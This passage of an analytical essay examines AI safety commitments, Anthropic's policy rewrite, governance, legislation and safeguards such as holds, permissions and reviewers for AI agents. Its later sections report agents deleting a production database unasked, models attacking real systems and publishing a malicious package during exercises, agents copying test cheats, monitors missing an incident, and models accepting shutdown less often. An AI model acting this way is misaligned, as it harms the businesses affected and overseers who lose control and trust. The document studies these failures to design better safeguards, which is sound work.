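Anthropic gave reasons for most of these changes, and some are persuasive. It said that testing every three months had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. But the May 2025 change was awkwardly timed, because Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard eight days before it first put level 3 safeguards into use. A company may learn what a standard requires only when it tries to meet it, but it may also decide a standard is wrong because it can't meet it. An outsider would have trouble telling which had happened.

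As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included its central promise, describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

### The new wording

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to separate what it plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strict safety standards are in the second group, and the 2026 policy states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists the cases in which the company still promises to delay.

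| If Anthropic's safeguards are not good enough and … | Promise in 2023 | Promise since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone | Pause | Delay, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with a comparable model has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival is careless | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | None |

The new promises also cover only "highly capable" models, which at the time meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the last case, the promise by July 2026 was that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing".

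The last row is also the most likely case. If Anthropic has five close rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all five are careful is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. One careless company is enough to release Anthropic from its promise, much as one threatening neighbour could release a country from the arms freeze in Bryan's treaties.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was what it called a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. In the 29 months the promise lasted, it had therefore never required Anthropic to pause while rivals continued, and the company dropped it when that began to look possible.

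Semafor quoted an insider who contrasted Anthropic's new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses told his crew to ignore this kind of second thought, but his case was easier, because the Sirens' song was short and he knew in advance what it would do to him. By 2026 Anthropic knew far more about AI safeguards than it had in 2023, so it could claim to be a better judge than it was then, though it also had far more money at stake.

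The old promise may have done some good. Anthropic wrote in its text for the British summit that its security and testing teams had to hire many more people to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time, and in 2026 it counted such pressure among the policy's successes. This is the company's own account, and nobody knows how much it would have hired otherwise. A promise with such a severe consequence also gives a company a reason to conclude that its model has not crossed the threshold, just as a deficit limit gives a government a reason to adjust its statistics.

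### OpenAI's exit clause

Ten months earlier, in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

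The two companies' clauses are similar but differ in what has to be proved. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it has evidence that a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has strong evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. Companies will often lack such evidence because they know little about each other's safeguards. Without it, OpenAI's requirements still apply, but Anthropic has made no promise to delay.

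OpenAI's condition is also easier for outsiders to check, because a rival's release is a public event. But OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met, and it can rewrite the clause.

### What the critics say

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day, in a listing that raised a record sum of more than $81 billion. The statement says that the company "has quietly weakened its safety pledges" and "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

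The complaint about weaker pledges is correct, but "quietly" doesn't fairly describe the February rewrite, which Anthropic (2026) announced on the day and explained. The word fits the small revisions better. The signatories probably agree on less than their number suggests. They include Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for his work on contracts, and Nate Soares, who heads an institute that has long warned of extinction from AI. But Constantin (2026) points out in *Not a safe AI company* that they also include Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. He presumably doesn't want Anthropic to restore its promise to pause.

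The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. Anthropic's argument treats its rivals' speed as fixed. The argument is weaker if those rivals are hurrying partly because Anthropic is, and each company can make the same argument about the others.

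The change also makes later promises less believable. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. Rivals that might have paused in return now have less reason to expect Anthropic to keep a promise to pause. Chinese farmers in the 1980s similarly had trouble relying on their government's promises.

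### A trust with a rising threshold

Anthropic's board can rewrite the policy alone, so the policy's durability depends a good deal on who chooses the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the main document for its listing, describes a special class of shares that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees are supposed to be financially disinterested, and their shares pay them nothing. Elster admired this kind of separation of powers in independent central banks.

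The trust has modest formal powers over the safety policy. The board must consult it about a change but doesn't need its consent. But if Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because other companies' models are already as dangerous, the trust must explicitly approve the report that makes this case. That requirement is part of the policy, so the board could remove it after consulting the trust, which makes it about as weak as Poland's two-thirds rule. In April 2026 the trust also gained the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

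A supermajority of shareholders can overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped to design the trust, explains that the required supermajority grows over time, as the company's technology becomes more powerful. None of the constitutions discussed earlier has a threshold that rises automatically. A rising threshold is a good idea because the temptation to remove the trust probably grows with the company's value.

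Outsiders have had difficulty telling how strong the threshold is. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' conduct, complained that Anthropic had not published the trust's details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In October 2026, shortly before the listing, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. At that time the trust's directors held only three of the seven board seats, because one of its four was vacant.

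The listing gave the founders a much larger role. Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, though not on the trust's directors. Outside investors therefore cannot assemble a supermajority of these votes without the founders. The founders would need about a third of everybody else's votes to pass a change that required two thirds of the total, and about 70% of them if it required 85%.

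According to Mowshowitz, the founders can in practice overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees received a separate class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters. This arrangement guards fairly well against impatient investors, but less well against the founders, who also run the company. Its value depends on whether employees would vote differently from their bosses, just as the value of a second legislative chamber depends on how often it disagrees with the first. Some employees would, since two current ones publicly agreed with Coxon when he resigned. But many own stock and would lose money if a pause lowered its price.

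OpenAI made an agreement with state attorneys general in October 2025, when it changed its corporate structure. The attorneys general are outside the company and own none of it, so they are closer to Elster's idea of an external enforcer than anything in Anthropic's structure. But they can agree to relax the terms. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said it wouldn't surprise him if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement if its structure kept it from getting a good price for its shares.

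### Laws, bills and an eight-minute fine

Governments could impose delays that a company's board cannot remove. So far, American lawmakers have passed only disclosure rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the British research institute GovAI, notes that voluntary policies like Anthropic's were a foundation for several of these rules.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
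| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | An advanced model would need government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

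Neither state law requires a company to pause. California's law does require a company to follow its published framework, which gives a voluntary promise some legal force. The company may still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would not have prevented the rewrite of February 2026 even if it had existed in 2023.

New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the company earns $1 million about every eight minutes. If a new model would raise revenue by just 1%, delaying it for a week would cost about $13 million, and even a certain fine would not make the delay worthwhile. New York may well enforce its fine, but the amount is too small to matter, unlike Europe's deficit fines, which would be large enough to notice if ministers ever imposed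 them. For a developer that only just meets the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.2% of revenue, though bad publicity might cost either company more than the fine.

The MONITOR Act would be a much stronger restraint, because a company would have to wait for officials to approve a release. If officials were slow or short of staff, the delay could grow without anyone deciding to extend it. Approval before release also comes too late for some dangers. The break-ins of July 2026 happened during tests, and a company can use a model for its own research long before selling it. Anthropic's 2023 promise covered training as well as release.

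A limit on the growth of capabilities would apply earlier, but it would require someone to measure them. Anthropic has found this difficult even for a single threshold, AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. It changed the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A legal limit would need a definition that held up even when companies had strong incentives to dispute it.

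Senator Bernie Sanders said in September that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development altogether.

### What a year of delay amounts to

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts the longest tasks that a model completes half the time. Fudan University's summary of a report that Anthropic published in June gives a doubling time of about four months. If task length keeps doubling every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during a delay of t months.

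| Length of delay | Rise if doubling takes 3.6 months | Rise if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 8-fold |
| 18 months | 32-fold | 23-fold |

METR found that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. On the faster trend, models could handle tasks of about 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) after a year and about 860 hours (five working months) after 18 months. The trend rests mostly on software tasks and may not hold, and being able to work ten times as long does not make a model ten times as dangerous. Still, a rule can quickly fall behind. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after the law passed, so on this trend lawmakers would be writing rules for models that could handle tasks 32 times as long as today's.

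The effect of a delay also depends on who has to observe it. If a company with a three-month lead over its nearest rival pauses for three months, the rival catches up. If it pauses for twelve, it ends up nine months behind, and the rival's models can handle tasks nearly six times as long as its own can. The delay then helps the rival and its customers, but it helps the public only if the paused company's models were the main danger or its example persuaded others to stop. Ethiopia had a similar experience with the League of Nations' waiting rule.

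If every AI developer pauses, the leader keeps its lead. Software companies can use the time to repair weaknesses before new models can exploit them, and researchers can improve their methods for controlling AI. Altman had this in mind when he said, after the Hugging Face breach, that the industry might have to slow down to let society "harden".

In June 2026 Anthropic argued for a pause of this kind, saying that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but that rivals would race ahead if one company stopped alone (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). The following month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one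 became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Companies may accept a worldwide restraint more readily than a promise to stop alone because, like Europe's deficit limit, it would also bind their rivals.

A general pause would be hard to arrange. In a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic concluded that a pause would need the agreement of several well-resourced companies in several countries. They would also need a way to check on each other, like states that agree to freeze their forces. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and named Elon Musk as someone who would never agree to one. Other sceptics suspected a business strategy, as Anthropic had confidentially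 filed for its listing only days before. Calling for a restraint is convenient for a company that doesn't expect to have to observe it, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

Even a pause that everyone observes is open to objections. It would delay any benefits of the next models, for instance in medicine. If companies kept buying chips during the pause, progress could be faster afterwards than it was before. The evidence of danger is also likely to be ambiguous when the decision has to be made. A company that stops the whole industry for a year over a risk that turns out to be small will find it harder to persuade others the next time. Supporters of a pause can answer that the harm from failing to pause may be irreversible, but this justifies only a limited number of false alarms.

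Much of the case against pausing gets weaker as the pause gets shorter. At METR's rate, a company that stops training for three weeks falls behind by a factor of about 1.14, compared with a factor of ten for a year. That may be why companies paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, when they had a specific fault to repair, even though each had rivals who might not have waited.

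## Delays and second approvals for AI agents

Elster's case for delay relies on passions that fade, and nothing like that happens inside a paused AI agent (a model that takes actions, such as running commands or making payments). Its next action depends on its weights, the fixed numbers that training produced, and on its input text, which includes its instructions and a record of its work so far. If an operator pauses the agent for an hour and then lets it continue, both are the same as before. The agent may still act differently because its output is partly random, but the pause doesn't change the odds of a mistake.

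A wait can therefore help only if something else changes in the meantime. New information may arrive, the model may reason further, or another reviewer may look at the plan. Trading halts help similarly, by giving buyers time to respond while the selling programs are paused.

### Nine seconds and thirty-four hours

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, did it with a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Nobody had asked for the deletion, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails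 fix that*, written for Railway, says the agent was trying to fix something unrelated.

Railway already held deletions for 48 hours if a customer made them on its website, but deletions requested by programs took effect at once. A hold would almost certainly have prevented most of the damage, because the company's service failed immediately and its staff could have cancelled the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway now applies the 48-hour hold to requests from programs too, and delays the deletion of backups.

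Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models attacked real outside systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Speed was not the problem in these break-ins, since each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

The most serious run, by Claude Mythos 5, included a long accidental delay. Within its first 70 actions, the model decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. It had trouble registering an account and did not publish anything until about action 1,400. Anthropic later used copies of the record to ask the model, at many points in the run, whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its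 answers just after it made the decision, but in almost none by the time of publication.

The delay did not lead the model to reconsider. Its record filled up with its own earlier steps, in most of which it had treated the internet as a simulation, and it interpreted new evidence on that assumption. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for only 1% of its actions.

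Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in 40% when it had taken three more turns since. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Delay gives an angry person time to calm down, but here a few more turns weakened the effect of the warning. A reminder at the moment of a dangerous action should therefore work much better than one at the start of a long task.

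A person who checked in during those hours and told the model plainly that the system was on the public internet might well have stopped it. In replays that included an unambiguous statement of this fact, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

### Permissions never granted

Removing an agent's ability to take an action works regardless of the agent's judgement. Railway offers access keys with different scopes, from everything in an account down to a single project or part of one. The PocketOS agent found a stored key with the broadest scope. With a key limited to its task, it could not have deleted the main database. Anthropic likewise believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had actually been cut off from the internet.

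However, the safeguard has to make the action impossible, not merely forbid it. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted data on more than 1,200 executives during what its user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a "code and action freeze", according to Fortune (2025). The freeze evidently did not block the agent's commands, so it had no more force than the French assembly's three-day rule. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but this is poor evidence that it had, because language models learn from many human apologies. Anthropic's false statement about internet access was arguably worse than saying nothing, since it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

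Narrow permissions take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that someone must configure each new capability in a sandbox, a closed-off space where an agent can do little harm. Users also remove restrictions they find tiresome. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, begin with permission checks switched off.

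Giving a model permission to quit produced one of the more promising results. In another of the four incidents, an unreleased research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down, and searched other people's systems for it. Anthropic replayed this with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When the replay began at the discovery that the target was gone, the model quit within four turns every time. It quit within ten turns in only 40% of replays that began after it had started to debate whether the internet was real. Elster's devices all restrict what a person can do, but an agent that isn't allowed to give up may need permission to quit more than another restriction.

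### Holding what cannot be undone

If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, each dependent on the one before, a ten-minute hold on every action would add nearly seven days to a day's work. Most of that delay would protect nothing, because an agent's typical action is reading a file or running a test.

Let p be the chance that an action is a mistake, c the chance that someone catches the mistake during the hold, and L the loss if nobody does. The hold prevents an expected loss of p × c × L, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. Suppose one action in 10,000 is a mistake, someone would catch 90% of mistakes, and each hold costs $1 in lost time. Ten of the day's 1,000 actions could each destroy something worth $50,000, and the other 990 could each do $10 of damage.

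| Actions held | Cost of the holds per day | Expected loss avoided per day |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 dangerous ones | $10 | $45 |
| The other 990 | $990 | $0.89 |

Holding only the dangerous actions is clearly worthwhile, while holding everything costs about twenty times what it saves. The figures are invented, but the conclusion is the same whenever a few actions carry most of the risk. This depends on sorting the actions correctly and applying the hold however an action is requested. Railway's old hold applied to people using a website but not to programs.

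Deletions are the easiest actions to hold. The provider can hide the data but keep a copy, so the agent can continue working and the owner can still cancel the deletion. Buyers seldom use cancellation rights, but a company that has lost its database has a strong reason to use one. The length of the hold should depend on how soon somebody will notice the loss. April 24 was a Friday, so a 48-hour hold would have ended on Sunday. That was long enough to notice a failure that stopped customers' bookings, but perhaps not the loss of old records that nobody opens at a weekend.

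Publication needs a waiting period instead, because nobody can recall what others have already copied. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, so even a short hold on new packages would have kept it from ordinary users. It might not have prevented the harm, though, because Anthropic believes the fifteen outside systems that installed the package all belonged to security firms that open new packages to inspect them. One system leaked its credentials in the process, and the model used them to enter the firm's database. A hold on payments would also have to come before the money leaves, unless the bank can reliably get it back.

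### People who click "approve"

A hold on a dangerous action achieves little if the reviewer isn't paying attention. The EU's AI Act tries to address this in *Article 14*, which requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and halt them with a "stop" button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026 to systems such as those used in law enforcement and employment, but National Law Review reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027.

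The act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom.

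Evidence from coding agents suggests that approval can become a habit. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone is not enough to show that users approve out of habit. The company therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

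Anthropic was selling the alternative, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands, and has since made it the default for most individual and team users. The testers also worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding a real business might do better. But fatigue would explain a decline within the session more easily than a general lack of interest in the study would.

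If two reviewers independently catch 13.6% of dangerous commands each, together they catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). If both are tired and catch only 5% each, together they catch less than 10%. A two-person rule therefore needs both reviewers to pay attention, just as a second legislative chamber needs members who don't share the mood of the first. The word "separately" in Article 14 also matters, because a reviewer who sees a colleague's approval has less reason to look hard.

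Anthropic's figures also allow a rough test of whether people and the automated check miss the same things. The check let through 116 of the 1,053 commands. If the testers' successes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those, but they caught only 6. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well, so adding the testers raised the total caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

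People look more carefully when they are asked to approve something larger. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they show that someone has read the plan. It is probably better to ask a person about one plan and a few irreversible steps than about hundreds of commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

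### Longer reasoning as a form of delay

Extra reasoning, unlike an idle wait, changes the text the model works from. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects honesty. In one of their dilemmas, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost you a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. Models from several families recommended the honest or the deceptive option, either immediately or after reasoning for up to 64 sentences.

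The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered at once, and they generally became more honest the longer they reasoned. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate, according to experiments cited by Yuan and colleagues. This is evidence against the idea that a pause always makes people behave better.

The arguments in the models' reasoning did not seem to be what made them honest. Another model read the reasoning up to just before the decision and predicted the answer. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was honest, but no better than chance when it was deceptive. Deceptive answers were also much more likely than honest ones to change when the researchers reworded the question or ran it again. Yuan and colleagues conclude that honesty is the more stable answer in these models, and that almost any disturbance, including more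 reasoning, pushes them towards it. If so, longer reasoning helps because training left the models with a good default, and it might make answers worse where the default is bad.

Longer reasoning did harm in some older experiments. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) asked models trivial questions, such as how many fruits an apple and an orange make, surrounded by irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With the most distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%. With longer reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off also fell, from 60% to 47%, while the share for OpenAI's o3 rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend. These models are now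 well out of date, but the results are a reason to test longer reasoning on the model and task in question before treating it as a safeguard.

Longer reasoning has similarly mixed effects on resistance to attack. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that attacks on two OpenAI models generally succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, with important exceptions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made the models more vulnerable when attackers could see it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds most to models that are already robust, so it may help vulnerable models least.

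In one of Anthropic's incidents, a fresh reading of the evidence was more useful than longer deliberation. The research model that had lost its target spent about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) considering whether the internet it had reached was real, and ran tests to find out. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It had read 31% of its evidence as pointing to a real system, but a fresh copy of the model that saw the same evidence piece by piece put the figure at 66%.

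### Why ten copies are not ten votes

Having ten fresh copies of a model vote doesn't help ten times as much as asking one, because the copies share the same weights and usually the same training mistakes. If a model always gets the same fifth of questions wrong and the rest right, ten copies will vote unanimously on every question and be wrong as often as one copy.

Most cases are less extreme. If n votes each have variance v and any two have correlation ρ, their average has variance v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent votes has variance v/m. The two variances are equal when m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), so the average of n correlated votes is as steady as the average of m independent ones.

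| Correlation between copies | Ten copies are worth | Any number of copies is worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 votes | no limit |
| 0.2 | 3.6 votes | 5 votes |
| 0.5 | 1.8 votes | 2 votes |
| 0.9 | 1.1 votes | 1.1 votes |

More votes can even make errors more likely. When Anthropic replayed the research model's long deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. A simple majority vote across eleven such replays would have been wrong about 97% of the time. Voting averages out chance variation but keeps the model's bias, which in this case was towards the wrong conclusion.

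A stricter rule that required ten replays to agree unanimously before the model could go on would do better, because at least one would have objected about 94% of the time. But like other supermajority rules, it would also block acceptable actions. If each copy wrongly objects to a harmless action 5% of the time, ten copies would block 40% of harmless actions, so a unanimity rule is suitable only for the few actions that could do great damage.

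Reviewers that run on different models should help more than extra copies of the same model. Yuan and colleagues identified the dilemmas that each model answered deceptively when it responded immediately but honestly after reasoning. Of the dilemmas that at least one model in a pair corrected this way, both models corrected only 17% on average. Different models evidently have different weak spots, at least on these questions. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes from research on repeated sampling that extra attempts help when they are diverse and there is a reliable way to judge between them.

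A reviewer also loses its independence if it relies on the first model's account of events. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened reliably caught such behaviour.

### Agents that see each other's work

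Agents that work together influence one another, which raises the correlation further. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Agents running on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

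A second approval can stop a bad piece of work but leave it visible as an example. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who could see a cheat in the shared record then cheated themselves. The rejected code still showed them a method that passed the test, so it would be sensible to remove rejected work from the shared record.

Fresh starts and warnings worked better. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 when an honest agent had posted a warning and to 2 when there were two warnings. When the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Models also differed greatly.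 Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Teams can also go wrong when no one cheats. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and stay under a cost limit, but it couldn't do both, so the builders had to choose between the two goals. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by a team of nine agents running on Claude Mythos Preview than for those built by a single agent. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's teams did almost as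 well as a single agent.

Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from work that no agent on the team treated as its own job. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to find that it missed patients, or to fix it when they did. Those three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having the agents review each other's work, with and without instructions to look for safety problems, and giving them a group chat, but none of these reliably helped.

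The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety goals with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. This is a reason to make a named reviewer responsible for catching problems, rather than add approvals in the hope that somebody will. The same may be true of Article 14's two human checkers, if each can assume that the other has looked. The safety lead in these experiments could make up for what the other agents neglected, but it ran on the same model as they did, so it probably had the same blind spots.
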